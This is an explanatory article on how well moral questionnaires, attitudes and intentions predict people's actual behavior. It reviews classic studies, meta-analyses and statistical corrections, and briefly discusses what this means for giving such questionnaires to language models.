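# How Well Human Moral Questionnaires Predict Behavior, and What That Implies for Testing Language Models

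## What does it mean for a moral questionnaire to predict behavior?

A moral questionnaire is a set of statements that people rate, and psychologists use the ratings to estimate people's moral values, traits or reasoning. They use such questionnaires to compare individuals, political camps and cultures, and they use hypothetical dilemmas for much the same purpose. Both methods record only people's answers, so researchers must observe what the same people do to learn whether those who give more caring or more honest answers also behave that way. The same question has recently come up for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because researchers now give them the same tests.

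### The questions people answer

One of the most widely used instruments is the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* by Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008). It is based on the theory that people everywhere share a few basic moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) but weigh them differently. In the first half, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). For example, "Whether or not someone was cruel" counts toward care. In the second half, they use another six-point scale to rate their agreement with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue", which counts toward purity. Each concern has six items, so a respondent gets five scores between 0 and 30. Two more items, including one about whether being good at math bears on right and wrong, are there only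 to identify people who are not paying attention. The average politically moderate American scores 20.2 on care, 20.5 on fairness, 16.0 on loyalty, 16.5 on authority and 12.6 on purity.

Only one of the questionnaire's 30 scored items asks respondents what they would do in a specific situation. They imagine being a soldier who disagrees with an order, and rate whether they would obey anyway. The other items ask about standards, feelings and opinions. A high care score therefore shows that someone regards cruelty and suffering as morally important, but whether that person will give up money or time for a stranger would need to be tested separately.

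Much of the evidence that the scores are meaningful is also verbal. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier studies linked care scores to empathy and pacifism, authority scores to respect for tradition, and purity scores to disgust sensitivity. It also lists links to a few behaviors, including religious attendance, voting and charitable giving. The same paper introduced a successor, the MFQ-2, which splits fairness into equality and proportionality and drops the relevance ratings. Respondents rate how well each of its 36 statements describes them, according to *The immorality of too much money*, a later study in 20 nations.

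A sacrificial dilemma is a choice between letting several people come to harm and harming fewer. The standard case is the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) collected answers from 70,000 volunteers on a website. Averaged over countries, 81% favored the sacrifice in the switch version and 51% in the footbridge version, and the sacrifice had more support in the switch version in every country. The sample was not representative, since about a third of the volunteers were young, college-educated men.

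Awad and colleagues asked what the man in the picture *should* do. Other researchers ask whether the act is acceptable, or what respondents *would* do in his place, and the wording changes the answers. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, cite a study in which 85% of people said they would act but only 65% considered it permissible. In another, about half said they would act, although two thirds thought it wrong. By contrast, when Jiang and Harvey asked English participants to estimate how many people out of 100 would find the act acceptable, the estimates were higher than the participants' own stated likelihood of acting. Only answers to the "would you" question are predictions of the respondent's own behavior, so it matters which question's answers a study compared with real conduct.

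### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a measure's results are, either when someone repeats it or across its items. For consistency across items, psychologists usually report Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as people's answers to a scale's items rise and fall together. The customary minimum is .70, and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire scores around that. *Risk perception and behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of lockdown compliance, reports that the questionnaire's developers originally found alphas from .65 to .84 and had put breadth of content ahead of consistency. Some translations have much lower alphas. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, a test of the Dutch versions, found alphas below .53 for every scale of the 20-item short form. Low reliability weakens any link between scores and behavior, though statisticians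 can correct for it.

A reliable measure can still be useless for forecasting behavior. Someone might give honesty the same high rating every year and cheat every year. Predictive validity is how well test scores forecast behavior that researchers measure separately. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, give the example of test scores that correlate with job performance. Separate measurement is important because if respondents fill in a care scale and then report how often they help others, both measures are self-descriptions, and a wish to look good can inflate both.

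### Correlation and odds ratio

The usual measure of predictive validity is the correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. To compute it, researchers express each person's questionnaire score as a number of standard deviations above or below the group's average (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). They do the same for the behavior, multiply each person's two numbers, and average the products. If people who are above average on one measure tend to be above average on the other, most products are positive and so is r. If the two measures are unrelated, the positive and negative products cancel out and r is near 0.

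Many moral acts have two possible outcomes, such as returning a wallet or keeping it. For these, researchers often report an odds ratio. The odds of an act are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 60% chance means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The odds ratio is the number the odds are multiplied by when the questionnaire score rises by one unit. An odds ratio of 1 means no link, and values below 1 mean the act becomes less likely as scores rise.

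Odds ratios are easy to misread for two reasons. First, the "unit" can be a single point on a rating scale or a whole standard deviation, and the same data will give a different number in each case. Second, doubling the odds less than doubles the chance. An odds ratio of 2 raises a 50% chance to 67% and a 10% chance to 18%.

### How to read r = .20

A correlation of .20 between a moral questionnaire and a behavior sounds negligible when squared, which is the traditional way to interpret it. The square is .04, meaning that the questionnaire and the behavior share 4% of their variance (the average squared distance from the mean).

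Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, argue that squaring correlations is misleading, using a coin game as an example. A player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps each coin that lands heads. The nickel's result correlates with the total payoff at .447 and the dime's at .894. The dime is worth twice as much as the nickel, and its correlation is also twice as large. Squaring the correlations gives 20% and 80%, which wrongly suggests that the dime matters four times as much.

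A more concrete reading comes from Rosenthal and Rubin (1982), in *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect*. Suppose that half of all people score high and half score low, and that half of all people do the act in question. Then the percentage of high scorers who do it is 50 plus half of r times 100. For r = .20 that makes 60:

| | Helped | Did not help |
| --- | --- | --- |
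| 100 high scorers | 60 | 40 |
| 100 low scorers | 40 | 60 |

Predicting that every high scorer will help and every low scorer will not is correct 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The odds of helping are 1.5 for high scorers and 0.67 for low scorers, an odds ratio of 2.25. The table is exact when the predictor has only two values. When both measures are continuous and the researcher splits each at the middle, Funder and Ozer's approximation gives helping rates closer to 57% for high scorers and 43% for low scorers. The percentages also differ for acts that nearly everyone or hardly anyone does.

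That is ordinary by the standards of psychology. Funder and Ozer report average correlations of .21 in surveys of published social psychology, .21 in personality research, and .19 in a larger review of 708 pooled estimates. They add that the published averages are probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that found an effect. For comparison, they put the effect of ibuprofen-type painkillers on pain at .14 and the correlation between the height and weight of American adults at .44. They call .20 a medium effect that is of some use even in the short run. *An Effect Size Primer* (2009) applies a stricter standard, suggesting .20 as the minimum for practical significance and warning that values above .20 do not guarantee it.

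Both views are compatible with the table. A difference of 60 against 40 is useful to a charity that mails thousands of people, but it is a weak basis for judging one person, since 40 of the 100 high scorers did not help.

### The order of people and the level of the behavior

A correlation measures only one way that answers can match behavior. Suppose five people are going to play 20 rounds of a game in which they can cheat unobserved, and each first predicts how many rounds they will cheat in. The table shows their predictions and two invented sets of results.

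| | Forecast | Outcome A | Outcome B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Ben | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Chloe | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Dev | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| Eva | 8 | 14 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 10 | 4 |

In outcome A, everyone cheats in six more rounds than they said they would, so the forecasts badly underestimate the amount of cheating. But Ana, who forecast the least cheating, is still the most honest of the five, and Eva is still the least honest. The correlation between forecast and actual cheating is 1, because adding the same number of rounds to everyone's total doesn't change r.

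Outcome B is the reverse case. The group's average forecast, four cheats, was correct. But Ana cheated more than Ben, Chloe and Eva, and the correlation between individual forecasts and behavior is exactly 0. Knowing what each person had forecast would not have helped to identify who would cheat most.

Outcome A has perfect rank-order prediction, meaning that respondents who score higher also act in the predicted way more often. It also has a level gap, a difference between how often respondents say they would do something and how often they do it. An employer choosing among applicants needs the order, but a shopkeeper estimating how much stock will disappear this year needs the level.

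Real forecasts can correlate fairly well with behavior and still be far off on average. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) describes a large psychology class in which 90% of the eligible students said they would vote in a coming US presidential election, and 61% did. In one of Dunning's group's voting studies, possibly a different one, students' predictions about themselves correlated with their actual voting at r = .51. That correlation is well above .20, but it doesn't measure how far predicted turnout was from actual turnout.

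A fairly simple model can explain why people act on an attitude less often than they endorse it, while those who endorse it more strongly remain more likely to act. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, build on the psychologist Donald Campbell's 1963 proposal that some expressions of an attitude are harder than others, and that people with stronger attitudes will do harder things. Giving money to a cause is harder than ticking a box in its favor, so fewer people do it. In the version that Kaiser and Wilson favor, the strength of the attitude and the difficulty of the act together determine the probability that a person will act, and greater difficulty divides everyone's odds by the same factor. Suppose two people would endorse the cause with probabilities of 90% and 80%, which are odds of 9 and 4.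 If giving money divides the odds by nine, they would give with probabilities of 50% and 31%. Both are much less likely to give than to endorse the cause, but the person with the stronger attitude is still more likely to give.

This works only if each behavior is about equally hard for everyone, which Kaiser and Wilson say researchers must check in each setting. Donating $50 is harder for a poor respondent than for a rich one, and such differences can change the order.

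The level gap exists only where respondents have said what they would do, as in a "would you push him?" dilemma. A care score of 24 out of 30 doesn't predict any particular rate of helping, so it can't overestimate how often people help. For the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and most instruments like it, predictive validity can therefore only mean rank-order prediction.

### Why the human figures matter for language models

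Researchers now give these questionnaires to language models and read the scores as signs of how the models will act. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to 15 models, mostly while the models played assigned characters. They present the work as a view of "moral behavior" and call the models' moral profiles useful context for deployment, but the data they collected were ratings from 0 to 5. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, object to such inferences, especially for agents, which are language models given tools and memory so that their output leads to actions. They note that when psychologists test people, answers that indicate extraversion must go along with extraverted behavior in the real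 world. Reading a model's high care score as a sign of careful conduct assumes a similar link between answers and behavior. Psychologists have had decades to look for that link in humans, so it helps to know how strong they found it to be.

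## How well do attitudes in general predict what people do?

Social psychologists were debating whether attitudes predict actions decades before anyone wrote a moral foundations questionnaire. An attitude is a person's evaluation of something as good or bad, such as a policy, an ethnic group, a brand, or a way of behaving. Ratings on a moral questionnaire are similar to attitudes, and the research on attitudes is much larger, so it gives a first idea of how well such ratings might predict behavior. Armitage and Christian (2003) point out in *From Attitudes to Behaviour* that psychologists long assumed that attitudes guide behavior, often despite compelling evidence to the contrary.

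### The hotels and the cheating students

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States by car with a young Chinese couple. Hostility to Chinese people was widespread at the time. Without telling his companions, LaPiere recorded how hotels, restaurants and campgrounds treated them. Of the 251 places they visited, only one turned them away. Six months after each visit, he wrote to the owners and asked, "Will you accept members of the Chinese race as guests in your establishment?" Of the 128 who replied, 118 (92%) said no. For comparison, he also asked owners of places he had never visited, and they gave similar answers. He published the results in 1934.

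Frymier and Nadler (2017), in *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors*, give several reasons not to read too much into the mismatch. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple. A clerk who disliked Chinese guests may have disliked making a fuss or losing a sale even more. The couple were also traveling with a white man, and his presence may have changed how people received them. The question in the letter was about a whole ethnic group, but the clerk was responding to two particular people, and LaPiere himself thought their neat appearance and smiles had helped. Almost half of the owners never replied.

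The study also couldn't test rank-order prediction, meaning whether the more hostile owners were more likely to turn the couple away, and this limit matters more for judging questionnaires. LaPiere found an enormous gap in level, with 92% of those who replied saying they would refuse and only one refusal in 251 visits. But with just one refusal, there was almost no variation in behavior for the answers to correlate with.

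Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that LaPiere's complaint was that questionnaires fail to measure true attitudes, meaning tendencies to act in a certain way. They think textbooks misread him when they say, as they often do, that he claimed attitudes have no bearing on behavior. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, quotes his remark that social attitudes are "seldom more than a verbal response to a symbolic situation". LaPiere wanted researchers to use questionnaires only for issues that stay symbolic, and his example was forecasting votes from political surveys.

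In 1937 Stephen Corey measured students' attitudes toward cheating and compared them with an objective measure of how much the same students cheated in class, the kind of comparison LaPiere's data didn't allow. The correlation was .02. By the method that converts r = .20 into 60 correct predictions out of 100, a correlation of .02 gives 51, while a coin flip would give 50. Armitage and Christian note that Corey's scale was highly reliable, so low reliability can't explain the result.

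### Wicker's review

In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies of attitudes toward topics including ethnic groups, jobs and breastfeeding. The correlations between attitude and behavior averaged about .15 and rarely exceeded .30, though a few reached .60. Wicker concluded that attitudes were far more likely to be "unrelated or only very slightly related to overt behaviors" than closely related to them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Theory of Reasoned Action* (Schulze and Wittmann, 2003) says the review even raised the possibility of giving up attitude as a scientific concept.

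A correlation of .15 means that roughly 58 of 100 people with a favorable attitude would do the act, against 42 of 100 with an unfavorable one. This correlation is weak, but not far below the average of .21 in published social psychology. It was probably shocking partly because people had expected attitudes to predict behavior better. In 1935 Gordon Allport, a leading psychologist, had called attitude probably the most indispensable concept in American social psychology, and it had that standing largely because people believed that attitudes direct behavior.

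Critics objected to Wicker's choice of studies. Frymier and Nadler report that most were laboratory experiments, and that surveys of everyday behavior had found stronger links. For example, a large voting study from 1960 found that people's attitudes toward the candidates were closely related to their votes, a use of questionnaires that LaPiere had accepted. A broader review in 1976, which included such surveys, found a small to moderate correlation between attitudes and behavior.

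The dispute led researchers to ask when attitudes predict behavior and what comes between the two, rather than whether they do. One early answer was that many old studies had used a very general attitude to predict a very specific act. Later studies often matched the attitude to the act more closely, which is one reason the later averages are higher.

### What the meta-analyses found

Wicker summarized 42 studies in prose. Later reviewers used meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically and gives larger studies more weight. Because correlations are awkward to average, reviewers commonly convert each correlation, r, into a number called z, using the formula z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. They then average the z values, weighting each by its study's number of participants minus three, and convert the average back into a correlation.

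Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, reviewed 88 studies and found a mean correlation of .38. In terms of the earlier table, 69 of 100 people with a favorable attitude would do the act, compared with 31 of 100 people without one. Other reviews found similar correlations. Schulze and Wittmann list one from 1994 that covered 396 studies and averaged .39, and one from 1993 that covered 138 and averaged .47. The lowest average in their list is .21, from only 19 studies. Wallace, Paulson and colleagues (2005), in *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?*, estimated a correlation of .41 for acts of average difficulty under average social pressure, and .30 when difficulty and pressure were both well above average. These reviews partly draw on the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem.

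*Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) reports the highest of the well-known averages. It pooled 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants and found a mean correlation between attitudes and behavior of .52 under a model that assumes one true correlation for all studies, and .51 under a model that lets it differ from study to study. The .51 is safer to quote because the true correlation clearly did differ. Correlations in single conditions ranged from −.24 to .81. Many conditions had only 15 or 20 participants, so some of this spread was inevitable, but a statistical test showed about twice as much variation as chance alone would produce.

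Glasman and Albarracín counted only behavior that researchers had observed, which makes their result more convincing than an average that includes people's own reports of what they did. But they were studying how new attitudes form, so they chose experiments on things the participants had never come across. In 46% of the conditions the topic was whether a university should introduce comprehensive exams, and in 31% it was a set of puzzles. In a typical exam study, students read arguments for or against the policy, rated their attitude toward it, and then voted on it in a laboratory poll. The researchers measured behavior immediately after measuring the attitude in 44% of the conditions and within about two weeks in the rest.

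Only one of the 41 studies took place outside the laboratory. During a housing shortage at Cornell University, Regan and Fazio (1977) asked new students what they thought of the shortage and gave them the chance to act on it, such as by signing a petition or writing to the housing office. Attitude and action correlated at .42 among students who were sleeping in temporary quarters and at .04 among those who already had a permanent room. Both correlations are below the overall average.

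Glasman and Albarracín's .51 is therefore a poor starting point for estimating how well a care score predicts helping. They deliberately left out religion, real social groups and health, subjects on which people tend to have old convictions and mixed feelings. Their average applies to new opinions about a single object that people can easily act on soon afterward. Kraus's .38 comes from a wider range of research and is the better general figure, though some of the behavior it is based on was self-reported.

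### Intentions predict better than attitudes

People can approve of giving blood and have no plan to do it. Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen built this distinction into a theory in 1975, and Ajzen later extended it into the Theory of Planned Behavior. In this model, an intention to perform a particular act depends on the person's attitude toward the act, on perceived norms (whether people who matter to them want them to do it) and on perceived control (how easy it seems). In simplified form:

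intention = w₁ × attitude + w₂ × perceived norms + w₃ × perceived control

Researchers ask about all four and estimate the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ from the answers. The attitude comes from beliefs about consequences, which for a blood donor might include saving a life and feeling faint. Researchers calculate it by multiplying how likely a person thinks each consequence is by how good or bad it would be, then adding up the products. The intention then predicts the behavior. Perceived control improves the prediction somewhat, because a person can fully intend to give blood and find the clinic closed.

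Researchers commonly cite a correlation of about .47 between intention and behavior. This is consistent with the eight averages that Schulze and Wittmann collected, which range from .41 to .62, with six between .41 and .47. Some of these averages cover a single field, such as exercise or health. Interpreted as before, a correlation of .47 means that about 74 of 100 people with a strong intention would act, compared with 26 of 100 with a weak one.

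Armitage and Conner (2001), in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, reviewed 185 studies and found that the theory accounted for 39% of the variance in intentions and 27% of the variance in behavior (a correlation of .52 between predicted and actual behavior). So even a model designed to predict behavior, with questions about the specific act, left most of the differences in people's behavior unexplained. Some researchers have added a question about moral obligation, the sense that an act is right or wrong in itself. Schulze and Wittmann report that this improved predictions of people's intentions in most applications.

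When a moral dilemma asks what the respondent would do, the answer is most like an intention. A rating of how much cruelty matters is more like a very general attitude. Even the "would you" answer is only loosely comparable to the intentions in the studies behind the .47 figure, because those studies usually asked about things people had a real chance of doing, and few respondents expect to face a runaway trolley from a footbridge.

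### Does changing an intention change the act?

A correlation between intention and behavior does not prove that the intention caused the behavior. Someone who has jogged every morning for years will say she intends to jog next week, and she will probably do it, but her habit could explain both the answer and the jogging. Hagger, Hamilton and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *Effects of habit and intention on behavior*, a meta-analysis that estimated how strongly habit and intention are each linked to behavior and examined how far habit explains why people keep doing what they did before.

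An experiment can separate the two explanations. The researcher randomly assigns people to a treatment that strengthens their intention or to a control group, then compares what the groups do. Random assignment spreads old habits evenly across both groups, so habits can't explain a difference in their behavior. This is a stricter test than a correlation because behavior has to change after the intention does, not just go along with it.

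In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) found 47 experiments of this kind. Compared with the control groups, the treatments raised intentions by an average of 0.66 standard deviations (d = 0.66) and changed behavior by 0.36 (d = 0.36). If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person's intention was stronger than that of about 75% of the control group, but their behavior exceeded that of only about 64%.

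Webb and Sheeran describe this as a medium-to-large change in intention leading to a small-to-medium change in behavior, which is about what the correlation would lead one to expect. If intentions were entirely responsible for the correlation of .47, raising them by 0.66 standard deviations should change behavior by 0.47 × 0.66, or about 0.31 standard deviations. The experiments produced slightly more than that. The comparison is rough, because a treatment can also affect behavior directly, for instance by teaching people how to do something, and that would make intention look more powerful than it is. Webb and Sheeran also included only experiments in which the treatment significantly strengthened intentions, so the 0.66 doesn't show how easily intentions can be changed. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that intentions merely accompany behavior without causing it.

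A correlation between attitudes and donating is enough to forecast who will donate, whatever causes it, but a charity that hopes to raise donations by changing people's minds needs the experimental result.

### What inflates the averages

In many studies of attitudes and intentions, participants report their own behavior rather than researchers observing it. As with care scores and self-reported helping, this can inflate the correlation. Kraus found higher correlations in studies that relied on self-reports. The difference was q = .22, where q is the gap between two correlations after both are converted with the z formula above. Around his average correlation, a gap of that size would separate about .28 from .47. These two values only illustrate the scale, since q by itself doesn't determine the average for each kind of study.

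Armitage and Conner found that the Theory of Planned Behavior accounted for 31% of the variance in self-reported behavior and 21% of the variance in behavior that was observed or otherwise measured objectively. Those percentages correspond to correlations of .56 and .46. The .46 is for intention and perceived control together, and intention alone would ordinarily predict no better. The usual figure of .47 for intentions is therefore probably somewhat too high for observed behavior.

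Journals' preference for positive results probably raises these averages, as it does others in psychology. But Kraus found somewhat higher correlations among people who were not students (q = .17), so the field's reliance on students may have lowered its averages a little. Unreliable measures also lower them.

The more recent work considered here does not provide a clearly better general average than these. Researchers have tended to study narrower questions, such as the role of habits or whether implicit measures predict behavior better than asking people directly. Implicit measures infer attitudes indirectly, for instance from reaction times. In 2022, prompted by the debate over these measures, Dai and Albarracin published *It's Time to Do More Research on the Attitude-Behavior Relation*, which urged psychologists to return to the basic correlation between attitudes and behavior.

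The averages also combine acts that require very different amounts of sacrifice. Students who vote on an exam policy a few minutes after rating it lose nothing by voting in line with their rating. In Corey's class, a student who disapproved of cheating may have had to accept a lower mark to act on that view.

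## What makes the link between answers and actions stronger or weaker?

Stephen Corey found a correlation of .02 between students' attitudes toward cheating and how much they cheated. Attitudes predict voting much better. Schwartz (1978), in *Temporal Instability as a Moderator of the Attitude-Behavior Relationship*, cites a study in which attitudes correctly predicted the votes of 85% of the sample, on average, in US presidential elections from 1952 to 1964. He considers voting unusually easy to predict because there are few options, people often think the choice over, and they make it repeatedly, so some may infer their attitudes from how they voted before.

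Four things explain much of the variation in how strongly answers are linked to actions: how closely the question matches the act, how many acts the researcher counts, how much random error the measurements contain, and how much difficulty or social pressure people face. How firmly people hold the attitude also matters.

### Matching the question to the act

Every behavior involves an action, a target, a context and a time. For example, someone gives money (action) to a food bank (target) at a supermarket exit (context) on Saturday (time). A question can specify all four or leave some of them open. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, reviewed the existing research and concluded that attitudes predict behavior strongly only when the question and the behavior match in at least the target and the action. Psychologists now call this match compatibility. LaPiere's letter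 to the hotel owners had low compatibility with the behavior he observed.

Davidson and Jaccard (1979) tested the idea directly in *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation*. They asked women about their attitudes at four levels of detail, then checked two years later whether the women had used birth control pills during that time.

| Attitude toward | Correlation with using the pill |
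| --- | --- |
| Birth control | .08 |
| Birth control pills | .32 |
| Using birth control pills | .53 |
| Using birth control pills during the next two years | .57 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from naming the target and then the action. Adding the time period makes little difference, which fits Ajzen and Fishbein's conclusion. They had seen a similar pattern in *Population psychology*, an earlier survey of 270 married women in the American Midwest. Attitudes in that survey predicted family planning intentions less well the more the attitude question and the intention differed in specificity.

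A general question predicts a specific action less well partly because it misses people's other reasons for acting or not acting. A woman can favor birth control and not take the pill because she wants a child, prefers another method or suffers side effects. On the general question, she may score the same as a woman who takes it every day. Schwartz also suggests that a specific question makes people think about the circumstances they will face when they have to act.

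But compatibility may matter less than the table suggests. Schulze and Wittmann analyzed 27 studies that used Fishbein and Ajzen's models and found that better-matched measures correlated more strongly, but the effects were fairly small. Those models already call for matched questions, so the studies may have included few bad mismatches, which could explain the small effects.

A very specific question can also predict well because people are already doing what it asks about. Many of the women who liked the idea of taking the pill for the next two years were probably taking it already. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, summarize studies that measured attitudes first and behavior later. The average correlation was .30, but it dropped to .14 in the studies that controlled for past behavior. Specific questions also have a narrow use, since a woman's attitude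 toward taking the pill doesn't help predict whether she will give blood.

### Adding up many acts

A general attitude can predict behavior well if the behavior is equally general. In 1974 Fishbein and Ajzen measured students' attitudes toward religion and asked which of 100 related acts they had done, such as praying before meals and donating to a religious institution. The correlation between attitude and a single act averaged about .14. But an index combining all 100 acts correlated with attitude at roughly .6 to .7, depending on the attitude scale. Self-reporting may have raised both figures, but it doesn't easily explain the difference between them.

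Any single act has causes that have nothing to do with religion. A devout student may miss services because she has no car, and an unbeliever may go to please his grandmother. Over 100 acts, the effects of these unrelated causes mostly cancel out, but the effect of the student's attitude remains because it influences many of the acts in the same direction. Psychologists call adding up or averaging acts "aggregation."

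The personality psychologist Seymour Epstein made a similar argument about repeated observations of the same person. What people do on one occasion correlates only weakly with what they do on another, and some critics of his field had concluded from this that stable traits hardly exist. Epstein instead averaged each person's responses over many occasions. He showed in 1979 that reliability rises as researchers include more occasions, and that this holds for several kinds of response (Diener and Larsen, 1984, *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*).

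Aggregation works only if the acts are correlated. If people who return lost wallets are no more likely than others to give blood, a combined score for the two acts won't measure a general tendency to do good, however carefully the researcher records them. Even when aggregation works, it helps predict overall conduct rather than a particular act. Fishbein and Ajzen could predict quite accurately which students behaved more religiously overall, but not which of them would pray before dinner on a given evening.

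### How random error shrinks a correlation

Psychologists have a formula for how much random error weakens a correlation. Error spreads people's scores out, but it does nothing to make those who score high on the questionnaire also score high on the behavior. Since r measures everyone's distance from the average in standard deviations, and error has made the standard deviations larger, r goes down:

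observed r = true r × √(reliability of test × reliability of behavior)

The true r is the correlation researchers would find if they could measure both things without error. Reliability ranges from 0, when a measure contains only random error, to 1, when it contains none.

Researchers routinely report the reliability of their questionnaires but often omit the reliability of the behavior, which is usually lower. The reliability of a single act is roughly the correlation between what people do on two comparable occasions. Suppose the true correlation between answers and behavior is .50, the questionnaire has a reliability of .86, and one act has a reliability of .30. The observed correlation will be .50 × √(.86 × .30), or about .25, so measurement error alone cuts the correlation in half.

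Writing a better questionnaire would barely help here. Even a perfect one would raise the observed correlation only to .27. Watching people act more often helps much more. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a total or average of k comparable acts, where r₁ is the reliability of one act:

reliability of k acts = (k × r₁) / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

The formula follows from how variances add up. In the example, 30% of the variance in a single act comes from people's lasting tendencies and 70% from the quirks of the occasion. When we add up ten acts, each person's tendency is the same every time, so its contribution to the total is ten times as large and its variance is a hundred times as large (.30 becomes 30). The quirks are unrelated to one another and partly cancel, so their variance grows only tenfold (.70 becomes 7). Tendencies then account for 30/37 of the variance, a reliability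 of .81.

| Acts observed | Reliability of behavior | Observed r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | .30 | .25 |
| 3 | .56 | .35 |
| 5 | .68 | .38 |
| 10 | .81 | .42 |
| 30 | .93 | .45 |

Most of the gain in correlation comes from the first few acts. Adding more acts would never raise the observed correlation above .46, because the questionnaire scores would still contain some measurement error.

Researchers can also run the first formula backward, dividing an observed correlation of .25 by √(.86 × .30) to report a true correlation of about .50. The corrected figure suits a theorist who wants to know whether caring people tend to be helpful, but not a charity that has one imperfect questionnaire and wants to predict a single act, such as a donation next week. The correction also needs a good estimate of the act's reliability, which researchers can't get by watching each person act once.

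### Difficulty and social pressure

In some situations, people's attitudes make little difference to what they do. Generous and stingy employees may both give if their boss is standing next to the collection box, and perhaps neither will if giving means missing the last train home.

*Which behaviors do attitudes predict?*, a 2005 meta-analysis by Wallace, Paulson and colleagues, tested this idea with 1,001 effect sizes from 797 studies. The average correlation fell from .41 under ordinary conditions to .30 when pressure and difficulty were each one standard deviation above average. In terms of the earlier table, about 65 of 100 people with a favorable attitude would then do the act, rather than about 70. The hypothesis held for attitudes toward issues and social groups as well as attitudes toward performing an act.

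Part of that drop may come from the way correlations work. If 70% of people with a favorable attitude do an easy act, compared with 30% of an equally large group without one, the correlation is .40. If the act then becomes harder in the way that Kaiser and Wilson describe, with everyone's odds of doing it divided by nine, about 21% of the first group and 5% of the second will do it. The odds ratio is 5.4 in both cases, so attitude matters as much as before. But the correlation falls to .24, because fewer people act and there is less variation in behavior to predict. This is an example of range restriction, the shrinking of a correlation when people differ little on one of the measures. An odds ratio can therefore be the fairer measure for rare acts.

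Kaiser and Schultz (2009), in *The Attitude-Behavior Relationship*, doubt that difficulty weakens the link. In survey data from five studies of environmental attitudes and behavior, they found an average correlation of .54 that did not depend on difficulty overall. The correlation was lower for extremely easy and extremely difficult acts, but they think the cause was probably methodological. Range restriction would produce this pattern, because nearly everyone does the easiest things and hardly anyone does the hardest. The disagreement matters less for forecasting than for theories of attitudes, because a questionnaire explains less of the variation in an act that few people do, whatever the cause.

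Effort may also change how attitudes affect behavior. Bagozzi, Yi and Baumgartner (1990), in *The Level of Effort Required for Behaviour as a Moderator*, varied how hard it was for 166 business students to get access to the thing they had evaluated. When it took substantial effort, attitudes affected behavior only indirectly, by shaping what the students intended to do.

Conner and Norman report that intentions predict behavior less well as goals become more difficult. For health behaviors, intentions are also less predictive among people in deprived circumstances, possibly because the same goal is harder to achieve with less time and money.

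Wallace (1993), in *The behavior in attitude-behavior consistency*, compared types of behavior across 240 studies from 1937 to 1993 and found that attitudes predict whether people approach or avoid something better than they predict whether people help or harm someone. This is a problem for moral questionnaires, because helping and harming are much of what a care score is supposed to predict. The difference may be because both are subject to strong social norms, and because helping often takes time or money. Wallace also found that attitudes predict immediate behavior better than delayed behavior, and that attitudes toward persons and objects predict behavior better than attitudes toward groups and issues.

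People also differ in self-monitoring, the habit of adjusting one's behavior to suit the occasion. People who do it a lot act on their attitudes less consistently. Kraus estimated the difference in consistency between high and low self-monitors at q = .29.

### How firmly people hold the attitude

Kraus found a larger difference, averaging q = .39, for several qualities of the attitude itself: how certain people are of it, how stable it is, how easily it comes to mind, whether their feelings agree with their beliefs, and whether they have direct experience of what they are judging. Around his average correlation, a difference of that size would be the gap between correlations of about .20 and .53.

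Glasman and Albarracín explain such results in two ways. First, people are more likely to recall an attitude when deciding what to do if it comes to mind easily, and direct experience and frequent expression both make an attitude easier to recall. This may be why the Cornell students in temporary quarters acted on their views about the housing shortage, while those with permanent rooms mostly did not. Second, people often rebuild an attitude from whatever information they have at the time, so a questionnaire answer can be out of date by the time they act. Attitudes are more stable when people are confident in them, when they are based on information relevant to the act, and when all of that information supports the same view.

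Schwartz studied stability with a moral question and a real request. He paid students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem about a dollar to fill in a questionnaire on social issues. In one item, they rated how morally obligated they would feel if an institute for the blind asked them to read to its pupils a few times a week. Months later, the director of the Jewish Institute for the Blind, who had no apparent connection with the questionnaire, wrote to ask them for this kind of help. About 17% of the students agreed to come at least once. Schwartz counted promises made on a reply card and had no systematic record of who turned up.

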